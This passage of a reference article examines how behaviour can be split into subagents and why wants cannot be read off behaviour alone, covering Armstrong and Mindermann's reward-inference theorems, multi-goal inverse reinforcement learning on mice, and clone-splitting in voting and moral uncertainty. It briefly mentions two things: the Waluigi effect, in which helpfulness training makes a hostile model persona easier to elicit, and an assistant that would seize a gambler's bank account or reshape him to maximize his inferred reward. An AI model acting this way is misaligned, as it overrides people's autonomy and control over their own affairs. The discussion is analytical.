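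For the person who chooses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the requirement has the opposite problem, because no split into different parts meets it. A part can gain only if its own choices are more evenly spread than the person's. This person's choices are spread fairly evenly, so the parts that could gain are too similar for their differences to cancel out, and pooling them would produce more even choices than 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the requirement is only that no part loses, the single self meets it, because it has the same choice probabilities as the person.

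It is also unclear why the parts of a person should have to benefit. The requirement makes sense as a test of whether a coalition is stable, since members who lose by joining may leave. But a desire for sleep can't leave the person who has it. Requiring every part to gain also excludes many of the conflicts that led people to believe in parts, in which one part gets its way at another's expense. An example is Leontius's anger at his wish to look at the corpses.

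Lee and colleagues prove that a part can gain from belonging to the whole even though one of its own smaller parts loses. Whether every part benefits may therefore depend on how finely we divide the person.

### Components that need not be mechanisms

Lee and colleagues developed their theory mainly for language models, and they apply it to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to bring out a hostile persona. They represent the helpful persona, "Luigi", and its hostile opposite as parts of the model. They prove that if Luigi gains enough weight while the model's overall behavior hardly changes, and no persona on Luigi's side loses weight, personas that oppose Luigi must gain weight too.

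This proof starts from a particular set of personas, although Theorem 11 guarantees that other sets would produce the same behavior. The paper states that its theorems don't require the components to make sense to humans or to match any circuit or persona inside a trained model, and it describes names like "Luigi" as heuristic. Likewise, the first split can reproduce this person's evenings exactly even if nothing in their brain would choose sleep 42 percent of the time.

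## A gambler who keeps losing: wants, mistakes and the limits of inference

In the free evening example, the parts always acted on what they wanted. Real people also make mistakes, and once we allow for mistakes, it is hard to tell from someone's behavior what they want, even if they are not divided into parts.

A man spends every Friday night at a casino and has lost most of his savings there. He may want money and overestimate his chance of winning it, or he may know the odds and be paying for excitement, as other people pay for concert tickets. A friend who believes the first explanation might show him the odds or hide his bank card, while one who believes the second might leave him alone.

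Suppose a typical bet costs $10 and has a 20 percent chance of paying $40. On average he gets back $8, so he loses $2 per bet. If he only wants money but overestimates every chance of winning by 10 percentage points, he expects to get back $12 and takes the bet. If he knows the odds but the excitement is worth $4 to him, he takes it too. For any bet that costs *c* and pays a prize *W* with probability *q*, the bet's value to him is:

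- if he wants only money and misjudges the odds: *W* × (*q* + 0.1) − *c*
- if he also wants excitement and judges well: *W* × *q* − *c* + 0.1 × *W*

These are the same number, so if his excitement is proportional to the prize, both explanations predict the same choice for every such bet the casino could offer, as long as the true chance of winning is at most 90 percent.

We could tell the gambler the true odds and see whether he stops. If he carries on, he may be gambling for the excitement, or he may think the odds don't apply to him because he is lucky. If he stops, he may have corrected a mistaken belief, or hearing the odds may have made gambling less enjoyable.

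### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe this problem with two components. A *reward function*, *R*, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 that represents how much the person wants it. A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and ignorance. The pair is compatible with the person's policy, π, when *p*(*R*) = π. Only the reward function represents wants, so each pair is a decomposition into one subagent.

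"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that an observer already knows the gambler's whole policy, including what he would do after a lecture about odds and what he would say if someone asked why he bets. The paper proves that the observer still can't work out what he wants, because for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner produces the gambler's policy whatever reward function it receives. His behavior is therefore consistent with wanting money, excitement or a quiet life.

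Researchers already knew that behavior leaves other, milder doubts about a person's rewards. Doubling every reward, for instance, only changes the units. Watching someone in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining doubt if we know they are rational, but no number of environments is enough if we don't know how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions.

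All of the following pairs produce the gambler's policy:

| Planner | What the reward function rewards | What a helpful friend would do |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimates chances of winning, then maximizes reward | money | correct his beliefs |
| Judges chances well, then maximizes reward | money and excitement | leave him alone |
| Produces this policy whatever the reward | nothing (0 for every action) | anything, since nothing matters to him |
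| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | doing what he does (1 for that, 0 otherwise) | never interfere |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | not doing what he does (−1 for what he does, 0 otherwise) | stop him whenever he acts |
| Overestimates chances of winning, then minimizes reward | losing money | help him lose faster |

The paper uses the term *degenerate* for the pairs whose rewards are only 0, 1 or −1. These pairs restate the policy, either in the planner or in the reward function, and give no information about what he is trying to achieve.

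The last row is the first row with both signs flipped. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Applying −*p* to −*R* then reverses the signs twice:

−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(−(−*R*)) = *p*(*R*)

A man who wants money and pursues it in his usual way therefore behaves exactly like a man who wants to lose money but always chooses the action he expects to work worst.

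Opposite wants can also explain the same act without such a strange planner. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and expect to win because the cards favor her. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and think he has the tens because he seems so confident. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites. We could normally find out which is right by seeing what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this relies on many assumptions about how people work.

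### Can simplicity help?

Nobody believes that the gambler wants to lose money and is terrible at it. We might hope to exclude such explanations with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy. The instruction to do so is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
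2. Another short instruction is enough to build each degenerate pair from the policy. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest.
3. A reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgments about what counts as a mistake, is probably much more complex.

They offer the third step as a conjecture. One reason to believe it is that a reasonable pair needs a lot of detail. In a well-known experiment, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone also has to decide what counts as a mistake, and people's judgments about this vary with culture, with the individual and even with the order of the questions. Finally, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding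 one.

Critics have objected that a detailed explanation can be the shortest one. Newton's laws contain information about planets that have never existed, but they are much shorter than a list of the real planets' future positions. Similarly, if the gambler's behavior comes from a few wants and biases, those might be the shortest description of his policy. This is a good objection, and the theorems don't answer it, because they show only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair, whatever it is.

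How near depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. To exclude such tricks, the paper calls a language *c-reasonable* if the conversions between pairs, such as flipping both signs, never add more than *c* bits to the program. In such a language, the degenerate pairs are within *c* bits of the simplest compatible pair. But there is no agreed test for how small *c* should be, and its size matters. In the usual way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a pair that is 20 bits shorter than its rival is about a million times as likely.

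The sign flip is harder to rule out, because even if the reasonable pair is the simplest, the flipped pair needs only a few more bits. A programming language with a built-in command for "maximize" might slightly favor the gambler who wants money, and one with a command for "minimize" might slightly favor the gambler who wants to lose it, but it would be strange to decide what he wants by choosing a language.

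Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that their result about degenerate pairs still largely holds if complexity also includes the time a program takes to run. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That requirement excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but a mixture of them can still meet it. For example, the gambler might want nothing from Monday to Wednesday, when his planner just produces his policy, and on all other days want to do exactly what he does.

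### How badly a helper could go wrong

An assistant that tries to serve the gambler without knowing his reward function risks serving him very badly. The *regret* of a policy is how much worse it does than the best possible policy, according to a given reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which says that for any policy the assistant follows:

its largest regret under any reward function ≥ ½ × the largest regret that any policy could have

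Suppose the assistant can either block the casino's website or buy the gambler some chips, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to him. The largest possible regret is 2, when the assistant chooses an option worth −1 over one worth 1. Always blocking the website risks this regret, and so does always buying chips. Tossing a coin reduces the largest average regret to 1, and no policy can do better.

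The sign flip explains why. Take any reward function *R*, and let *B* be the score of the best policy and *L* the score of the worst. A policy that scores *V* has a regret of *B* − *V* under *R*. Under −*R* the best and worst policies trade places, so the same policy has a regret of *V* − *L*. The two regrets add up to *B* − *L* whatever the assistant does, so at least one is at least half of *B* − *L*.

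This is a worst case, and an assistant that is nearly certain the gambler doesn't want to be ruined can expect to do much better. But it can't get that certainty from his behavior, which fits both reward functions equally well. It has to rely on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake, which can't be learned from observation alone.

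Knowing the right reward function could create a different problem. If the gambler wants money and is bad at getting it, an assistant designed only to increase his reward would do better by taking over his bank account, or even by changing him into someone who always maximizes his savings. The paper acknowledges that its framework cannot yet represent a person's right to make their own decisions.

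### Giving the gambler several parts

Armstrong and Mindermann consider one planner and one reward function at a time. The following extension to several parts is this reference's own derivation.

Suppose the gambler has a cautious part that is in charge from Monday to Thursday and a thrill-seeking part that is in charge from Friday to Sunday. Each part has its own planner and reward function, and proposes an action in every situation. The combining rule, *C*, then selects one of the proposals. With *n* parts:

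π = *C*(*p*₁(*R*₁), *p*₂(*R*₂), …, *p*ₙ(*R*ₙ))

A model with one part is the special case where *n* is 1 and *C* passes on the only proposal. Allowing for several parts therefore rules out none of the pairs in the table of explanations above, so it can't reduce the ambiguity.

It also creates more. We can replace any part's planner and reward function with another pair that makes the same proposals, and the combining rule will still produce the same behavior. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to each part separately, any part could want anything at all. If we only flip signs, each part has two versions, so there are 2ⁿ versions of the whole person. The gambler has four:

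| Weekday part | Weekend part | What pleases the part in charge on Tuesday | What pleases the part in charge on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| wants savings, pursues them well | wants excitement, pursues it well | a raise | a trip to the casino |
| wants savings, pursues them well | wants calm, pursues it badly | a raise | a quiet evening |
| wants to waste money, does it badly | wants excitement, pursues it well | a large bill | a trip to the casino |
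| wants to waste money, does it badly | wants calm, pursues it badly | a large bill | a quiet evening |

If each of a person's ten parts can be either flipped or left as it is, there are 1,024 versions of that person. Specifying which parts are flipped adds only about ten bits to the description, one for each part, so simplicity is a weak basis for choosing between the versions.

This argument has two qualifications. First, a part that is indifferent to everything is its own opposite, so flipping it doesn't produce a new version. Second, the combining rule must respond only to the proposed actions. When the part with the larger number wins, as with the sleeper's planner and appetite, flipping one part's reward function changes the numbers being compared. The behavior then stays the same only if we also change the rule, for example by making it reverse the sign of that part's numbers before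 comparing them.

We could get rid of the flipped versions by assuming that every part is rational. This is a strong assumption, since it also excludes a part that misjudges the odds. Even then, we can't always tell which part is in control, because the parts sometimes agree. If the casino closes, the cautious part and the thrill-seeking part would both go home, so the gambler's departure doesn't reveal which of them was in control.

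The gambler's behavior also doesn't determine the number of parts. He may have a single rational part that likes casinos on weekends and savings on weekdays, or separate parts for Friday, Saturday and Sunday. If we can add a part for every option, as with the diner, rational parts can explain any choices.

### Finding the goals of mice in a maze

Researchers nevertheless have methods that infer a list of goals from a record of behavior and estimate which goal drove the behavior at each moment. These methods belong to *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers reward functions from behavior. Traditional versions look for a single fixed reward function, while versions with multiple intentions look for several and allow switching between them.

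Mice have provided a popular test. In 2021, Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues published recordings of ten mice that had been short of water and spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations. One location had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, divided these recordings into 238 stretches of 500 steps. Their algorithm starts with a guess about the goals and then repeats three steps:

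1. For each move, it estimates the probability that each goal was in control. This depends on how well the goal explains the move, and on how much weight a small neural network gives the goal after processing the mouse's path so far.
2. It retrains the network to match these estimates.
3. For each goal, it finds the reward function that best explains the moves, counting each move in proportion to the probability that this goal was in control.

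After about 140 rounds, the algorithm had found three goals. One led mice along a clear path to the water port, and another led them back to the entrance, which the researchers call home. The third, which they call exploration, had no main destination.

The recordings don't determine this answer on their own. The algorithm could find it only because the researchers assumed that:

- exactly one goal is in control of each move, so a mouse never compromises between water and home
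- the goals stay the same, and only control changes
- the mouse pursues the current goal almost rationally, with better moves exponentially more likely than worse ones
- the mouse plans as if it knew the maze, and values a reward 3 percent less for each step of delay
- control rarely changes abruptly, which the researchers encouraged by penalizing rapid switches
- there are three goals

The assumption of near-rationality rules out a mouse that hates water but is very bad at avoiding it. Even with all six assumptions, more than one reward function can explain the moves made under a single goal, so the algorithm also needs a convention for choosing among them.

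The answer can depend heavily on the assumptions about control. Suppose the network gives water and home equal weight, and a mouse turns left. If a mouse looking for water would turn left 90 percent of the time and a mouse heading home 30 percent, the probability that water was in control rises to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 percent. But if both would turn left 90 percent of the time, the probability stays at 50 percent. When two goals make a move equally likely, the estimate of which was in control depends entirely on the network. In the same way, nobody could tell which of the gambler's parts was in control when the gambler went home at two.

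### How many goals does a mouse have?

Sheng and colleagues tested their model on recordings that the algorithm had not used, with one to six goals. Scores closer to zero are better. If the scores are average natural logarithms per move, as their size suggests, we can convert them into the typical probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual move:

| Number of goals | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
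|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.871 | −0.760 | −0.646 | −0.587 | −0.546 | −0.521 |
| Typical probability of the actual move | 42% | 47% | 52% | 56% | 58% | 59% |

The researchers chose three goals because the maze has two obvious destinations, because they saw the improvement leveling off from four goals, and because an earlier study had used three. Yet going from three goals to six improved the score slightly more than going from one to two. They also applied the method to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The score again kept improving up to six goals, but they presented results for four because the segments became too short to interpret with five or more.

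Other researchers have found different goals in recordings of the same mice:

| Analysis | What switching depends on | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | the current goal | thirsty, tired |
| Ke and colleagues | the current goal and the mouse's location | water, home, explore |
| Sheng and colleagues | the path so far | water, home, explore |

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, chose two goals using a standard score that rewards a good fit but penalizes extra complexity. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, tried two to five and found that three fitted best. Zhu and colleagues used much shorter, more uniform stretches of the recordings, so the disagreement is not a clean example of a tie. But it does show that careful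 researchers studying the same animals can reach different answers about how many goals a mouse has.

The labels also make the goals sound more distinct than they are. In the analysis by Ke and colleagues, a mouse in the "explore" mode gets a reward of 0.7 out of 1 for reaching the water port from elsewhere, so a mouse that heads for the port may be in that mode.

Zhu and colleagues say that specifying the number of goals lets researchers decide how abstract the goals should be, according to their expertise and interests. In a different experiment, nine mice chose between two water spouts, and the researchers found both two and three goals reasonable. They chose three because it made more biological sense. This is a sensible way to produce a useful description, but the third goal is there partly because the researchers preferred a description that included it.

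Researchers haven't settled whether goals switch. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) instead recovers a reward function that can vary over time. Zhu and colleagues argue for abrupt switching because their model predicted behavior better than an earlier one with gradually changing goals. In their simulations, however, their model also did better when both models had only one goal, so at least some of its advantage must come from something other than switching.

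These methods can't determine whether the gambler misjudges the odds. From his movements around town, they might infer a "casino" goal and a "home" goal, assuming that he pursues each one sensibly. Under that assumption, his visits to the casino would show that he wants to be there, even if he goes because he misjudges the odds.

### People agree about many mistakes

If the gambler says that red is due because the last five spins were black, almost everyone will call this a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree on such judgments. Their theorems apply to human observers too, so they conclude that people must share normative assumptions that don't come from observation alone. An AI system could perhaps learn to use these assumptions too.

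Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for learning what people want. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of biases and wants, and the system generalizes from them well enough to make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain far more information about wants than the labels do. In the pessimistic one, wants and biases are too entangled for the system to separate them using a few examples. Armstrong argues that being swayed by an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste for something, and notes that moral concerns about purity use some of the same mental processes as disgust. The system would then need to understand wants before it could learn about them from books, because it has to know which sentences are sincere and which are lies, boasts or exaggerations.

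Copying the human ability to read other people might not avoid this problem. That ability is also somewhere in the brain, and Armstrong worries that it may be just as hard to isolate as the wants themselves.

People also tend to disagree about what counts as a mistake in difficult cases. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If our gambler learns that red is never due and keeps betting anyway, some people will think he is still making a mistake, and others will think he has shown what he likes. Even if everyone agreed about his mistakes, they might disagree about whether he has a thrill-seeking part or is a single self who enjoys risk on weekends.

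### A good approximation may be enough

In the discussion of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, one participant gives a more practical reply, arguing that a system doesn't have to infer wants perfectly if it can recognize when its model might not apply, and then ask. It could list every reasonable interpretation of what someone wants, invent cases where these interpretations conflict, and ask the person about them. Another answers that examples never determine how to generalize beyond them, so people have to supply that information, and that people often give contradictory answers about unfamiliar cases.

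Asking questions is a good way to resolve temporary ties. If we ask the gambler whether he would play the same games for tokens, his answer might show that he cares about the money. But his policy already includes his answer to every question, so two pairs that share his whole policy predict the same answers and differ only in whether they imply that those answers are true.

It is also unclear what a good approximation would be. The sign flip shows that a model can predict someone's behavior perfectly and still get their wants exactly backward. Less extreme errors can arise in practice. Ke and colleagues ran a simulation in which they knew the true goals. All four versions of their method predicted behavior better than a single-goal model, but only one recovered the true reward functions accurately.

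To decide whether to limit the gambler's bets, his bank would need to know whether he only wants money or also wants excitement. Suppose the bank replaces his $10 bets with $1 bets that have the same odds and a $4 prize. If he only wants money, his average loss falls from $2 to 20 cents per bet, so he is $1.80 better off. If he also wants excitement, a bet that was worth $2 to him is now worth 20 cents, so he is $1.80 worse off.

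## A job offer and the counting of drives

Someone who has just been offered a job in another city hasn't acted yet, whereas the gambler's friends could see what he did every Friday. The person with the offer may try to decide by listing the drives that pull each way and adding up the strengths on each side, but the answer can depend on how many drives are on the list.

Suppose the person starts with two equally weighted drives, ambition and attachment. Moving scores 10 on ambition and staying scores 8 on attachment, so moving wins. Then a friend says that attachment is two drives, love of family and love of friends, and that staying scores 8 on each. Staying now wins 16 to 10. The person could reply that family and friends should share attachment's original weight. Each then contributes 4, and moving wins again, 10 to 8.

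*Clone-splitting* is counting one part as two or more similar parts. It changes only the list of parts and their weights, not how the person feels.

### The same split under four rules

Adding up scores is only one way to combine drives. In a majority vote, ambition and attachment tie, but splitting attachment into two drives gives staying a majority.

Bargaining looks for a compromise. Suppose the employer would let the person spend part of the year in the new city and the rest at home. The mathematician John Nash's solution is to choose the compromise with the largest product of gains, where a part's gain is how much better it does than if the parts fail to agree. Let each drive get 0 without an agreement, and let *x* be the share of the year in the new city. Ambition then gains 10*x* and attachment gains 8(1 − *x*):

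- With two drives, 10*x* × 8(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 1/2.
- With attachment counted twice, 10*x* × 8(1 − *x*) × 8(1 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 1/3.

Logarithmic pooling raises each part's probabilities to the power of that part's weight, then multiplies the results. Suppose that ambition favors moving by 10 to 1 and attachment favors staying by 8 to 1.

| Rule | Ambition and attachment | Attachment counted twice | Family and friends share attachment's weight |
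|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | tie | stay, 2 to 1 | tie |
| Summed score | move, 10 to 8 | stay, 16 to 10 | move, 10 to 8 |
| Multiplied gains | half the year in the new city | a third of the year | half the year |
| Logarithmic pooling | 53% chance of moving | 35% | 53% |

Adding an exact copy of a part doesn't change the result under any of the four rules if the two copies share the original part's weight. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, explain why this holds when gains are multiplied. They raise each gain to the power of its part's weight, and *x*^α × *x*^β = *x*^(α+β), so two copies with weights α and β act like one part with their combined weight.

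Without weights, a player can often do better under Nash's rule by pretending to be two players. *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions* (1986) examines an alternative by the game theorist Ehud Kalai, in which each player gets the same fraction of the most they could have had. Under this rule, the person still spends half the year in the new city if family and friends both benefit from every day at home. But the paper points out that splitting can still help a player if the two halves can divide a gain between them. For example, if each day at home goes to either family or friends, each of the three drives gets a third of its maximum, and the person spends only a third of the year in the new city.

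Under some rules, copying a drive doesn't change the outcome, even without weights. If the strongest drive wins, as with the sleeper's planner and appetite, a second copy of attachment changes nothing, because 10 is still greater than 8. In a committee with vetoes, a copy blocks only the swaps that the original already blocks.

But a split can also divide a drive's strength instead of copying it. Suppose attachment gave staying a score of 12, and we split it into attachment to family and attachment to friends, with 6 each. Ambition then replaces attachment as the strongest drive, so the person moves. Summing the scores has the opposite weakness, because dividing attachment leaves its total at 12, but copying it raises the total to 24. Whether a rule is immune to splitting therefore depends on the kind of split.

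### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem since 1987, when the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced *independence of clones*. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone doesn't change who wins, unless that clone would have won, in which case one of the remaining clones must win.

Suppose four of a person's seven drives favor moving and three favor staying. The person then splits moving into renting and buying in the new city, and two of the four drives prefer each. If the option with the most first choices wins, staying now wins with three. An instant runoff avoids this by eliminating the option with the fewest first choices and transferring its votes to those drives' next choice, so moving gets its four votes back. According to *Cloning in Elections* (2014), the single transferable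 vote, which works this way, was the only well-known rule Tideman considered that passed his test. He proposed another, ranked pairs, which needed a correction in 1989 to pass in every case.

Tideman's clones are candidates, but the clones in the job offer are voters. Cloned voters aren't a problem in elections, because two people who agree about everything are still two people, and both should have a vote. Nobody can count drives the way we count people to find out whether family and friends are two voters or one voter counted twice.

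Near-clones are harder to deal with than exact ones. Delemazure (2026) proves this in *Independence of Approximate Clones* with an example, restated here with three cities. Fifty voters rank them Austin, Boston, Chicago, another fifty rank them in reverse, and one ranks them Austin, Chicago, Boston. Boston and Chicago are exact clones, and Austin and Boston are clones for everyone but the last voter.

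- If Austin wins, removing it should make its near-clone Boston the winner, but Chicago beats Boston by 51 to 50.
- If Boston or Chicago wins, removing the winner should make the other one win, but Austin beats either by 51 to 50.

So no rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can treat both pairs as clones. The same problem arises with a million voters and a single dissenter.

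Delemazure also tries a weaker requirement, that at least one of two near-clones can be removed safely. With four or more candidates, three rules that handle exact clones perfectly can fail even this requirement, however close the near-clones are. With three candidates and no tie for first place, instant runoff meets it if no more than a third of voters separate the near-clones, and the other two rules always meet it.

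Exact clones are rare among candidates in large elections. Delemazure found none in 1,070 sets of votes from local Scottish elections, even though parties often ran several candidates. But the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, so near-clones may usually do little harm.

The drives for family and friends are probably near-clones too. They agree about this offer but would disagree about a job in the city where most of the person's friends now live.

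### When the halves differ

Lee and colleagues show how to split a part into unequal halves without changing the person's behavior. Their Lemma 13 says that logarithmic pooling gives the same result after a split if two conditions hold:

1. The new parts' weights add up to the old part's weight.
2. The new parts, pooled with each other in proportion to those weights, reproduce the old part.

For example, family might favor staying by 16 to 1 and friends by 4 to 1. With equal weights, their pooled odds are √(16 × 4), or 8 to 1, the same as attachment's. If attachment had a weight of 1/2, family and friends each get 1/4, and the person's chance of moving is still 53 percent.

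If attachment has weight β and one of its halves has weight γ, that half has a share of γ ÷ β within attachment. Pooling attachment with ambition raises everything inside attachment to the power β, so the half's exponent becomes (γ ÷ β) × β = γ. Pooling all three drives directly would give it the same exponent.

Weighted scores work similarly, since family at 10 and friends at 6 still average 8, but majority voting doesn't. Suppose attachment has three equal parts, and love of family and love of friends favor staying, but love of a partner who has already moved favors going. If attachment casts one vote by majority, it votes to stay and ties with ambition, which votes to go. If the three parts vote separately, each with a sixth of the total weight, ambition and love of the partner together have two-thirds of the vote, and the person moves.

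Bargaining can also go wrong when the halves want different things. Suppose time in the new city is worth three times as much to ambition in winter as in summer, while attachment values all time at home equally. With equal weights, Nash's rule sends the person away for the whole winter and brings them home for the summer. Now suppose attachment is split into a family half that values only winters at home and a friends half that values only summers at home, each with half of attachment's weight. The family half would gain nothing from the old plan, so the product that Nash's rule maximizes would be zero. The rule now sends the person away for only two-thirds of the winter.

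### A gain for attachment and a loss for friends

A split can change which parts benefit even when it leaves behavior unchanged. This is why a part can gain from belonging to the whole while one of its sub-parts loses, as in Theorem 14 of Lee and colleagues.

A person might have two equally weighted drives that both favor staying, attachment by 4 to 1 and a dread of upheaval by 16 to 1. Pooled, they favor staying by 8 to 1, so the person stays more often than attachment alone would. Attachment's average satisfaction, again measured in log probabilities, rises from −0.50 when it chooses alone to −0.38 when the person chooses.

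An observer could instead divide attachment into a family half that favors staying by 64 to 1 and a friends half that favors moving by 4 to 1. With equal weights, the halves pool to √(64 ÷ 4), or 4 to 1 for staying, so by Lemma 13 the person's behavior does not change. But the friends half has an average satisfaction of −0.50 when it chooses alone and −1.46 when the person chooses. An observer who lists attachment as one drive will therefore conclude that it benefits from the arrangement, while one who lists the halves separately will conclude that the friends half is much worse off.

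We could make the loss as large as we like by choosing a friends half that gives staying a tiny probability and a family half that compensates. In any group whose parts all gain, we can split a part in the same way so that one of its halves loses. If the halves are exact copies of the original part, each gains as much as the original did. Halves that differ only slightly from the original also gain.

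### Where the first weights come from

Lemma 13 gives a rule for how new parts should inherit an old part's weight, but it doesn't determine what that weight should have been. Suppose two advisers help the person with the job offer. Ann starts with ambition and attachment at one half each, then divides attachment into family and friends at a quarter each. Ben starts with ambition, family and friends at a third each, then merges family and friends into attachment at two-thirds. Both follow the inheritance rule and can describe the person with the same list of drives, but Ann recommends moving and Ben recommends staying.

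Ben's list may look biased because it divides only one side, but the result still depends on the list when both sides are divided. If he also splits ambition into money and status, each adding 10 for moving, there are four drives, and moving wins by 20 to 16. If he then adds the neighborhood as a third attachment at 8, staying wins by 24 to 20. An adviser who chooses the initial list and weights everything on it equally can therefore recommend either answer. Requiring the parts of a drive to share its weight after a split does not prevent this, because the adviser still chooses which drives are on the list before any split.

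Past choices can help set the weights. Suppose the person, with the same attachments as now, once turned down a job that scored 7 for ambition and later accepted one that scored 9. The total pull of home must then be between 7 and 9 on the same scale, so Ben's equal weights, which put it at 16, are wrong. He can keep his three drives, but he has to reduce the weights of family and friends. Once past behavior determines the weights, the number of drives no longer affects the prediction.

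This doesn't help someone who has never faced a similar choice. It may also be the wrong evidence for someone who has always put work first and now wonders whether that was a mistake.

### Counting moral theories

Philosophers have the same difficulty with people who are unsure which moral theory is true. One proposal, My Favorite Theory, is to follow whichever theory seems most likely. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60 percent confidence in utilitarianism, which requires the killing, and 40 percent in a theory that forbids it. Under My Favorite Theory, she should therefore kill the one person.

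Then Sophie learns of two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and finds them equally plausible. She gives each 30 percent, so her favorite theory is now the one that forbids killing. The verdict changes even though both versions agree about this case and her total confidence in utilitarianism is the same.

One remedy is to merge theories that are similar enough. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman count two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a situation in which they give different instructions. This makes the count less arbitrary, but the test is so strict that few theories get merged. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe someone with 2 percent confidence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 versions of a theory that gives priority to the worse off. These versions disagree only in very rare cases but still count as separate theories, so the person must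 follow utilitarianism even when all 98 oppose it. The same test would count family and friends as separate drives because they might disagree on a single job offer.

A looser test that merges every pair of similar drives may make ambition and attachment the same part. Love of friends resembles fondness for colleagues, which resembles pride in one's work, which resembles ambition.

Gustafsson has also suggested merging theories whose values we can compare, then following the most likely group. But if we can't compare any of the 99 theories, each forms its own group, and the person with 2 percent confidence in utilitarianism must still follow it.

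Adding up confidence across theories works better. My Favorite Option chooses the act most likely to be permissible. For Sophie, that act is killing, at 60 percent, however many versions of utilitarianism she lists. But the rule ignores how much is at stake, so a 51 percent chance that an act is slightly better would outweigh a 49 percent chance that it is gravely wrong. Multiplying each act's value under a theory by the person's confidence in that theory, then adding the results, takes stakes into account and also gives the same answer when a theory is split into versions. This requires a common scale for the theories' values, though, just as adding 10 to 8 requires one for ambition and attachment.

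These remedies don't protect against every kind of splitting. When theories only rank the options, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord favor the Borda rule, which gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, weighted by confidence in the theory. Splitting a theory doesn't change the result, but splitting an option can. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) notes the same problem in ordinary elections. If ambition has 55 percent of the weight and attachment has 45 percent, moving beats staying. But if staying is divided into keeping the current apartment and renting a worse one nearby, ambition ranks the current apartment second and attachment ranks it first. The current apartment then gets 0.55 + 2 × 0.45 = 1.45 points and moving gets 2 × 0.55 = 1.1, so the person stays.

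Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find that bargaining also depends on how we divide decisions. Their example is Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters much more than the killing, and common-sense morality, under which the reverse is true. If she bargains over each choice separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should follow common-sense morality on the killing and let the two die, and follow utilitarianism on the donation and give to reducing extinction risk.

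A rule that is immune to splitting can still have other faults. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that My Favorite Theory can recommend a series of choices that are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person takes seriously, and that the same problem affects My Favorite Option and the Borda rule.

Confidence is a good source of weights for moral theories because probabilities have to add up. If Sophie is 60 percent sure that some version of utilitarianism is true, her confidence in the different versions must total 60 percent, however many there are. The number of versions would still matter if she had no view and divided her confidence equally among the theories on her list.

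Drives lack even this starting point. Only one of Sophie's theories can be true, but the person with the job offer has both ambition and attachment, so there is no probability of attachment to divide between family and friends. When past choices don't supply the weights, the person has to decide how much family and friends should matter compared with a career, which is the decision they listed their drives to help them make.

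## A user who scrolls for hours and regrets it

The person with the job offer has to weigh their own drives, but a social media company has to work out what millions of strangers want, mostly from records of what they watch. Suppose Tom opens a video app at eleven at night, scrolls until one, and says the next day that he wishes he had stopped much sooner. If the company takes viewing time as a sign of what he wants, it will try to keep him watching longer the next night.

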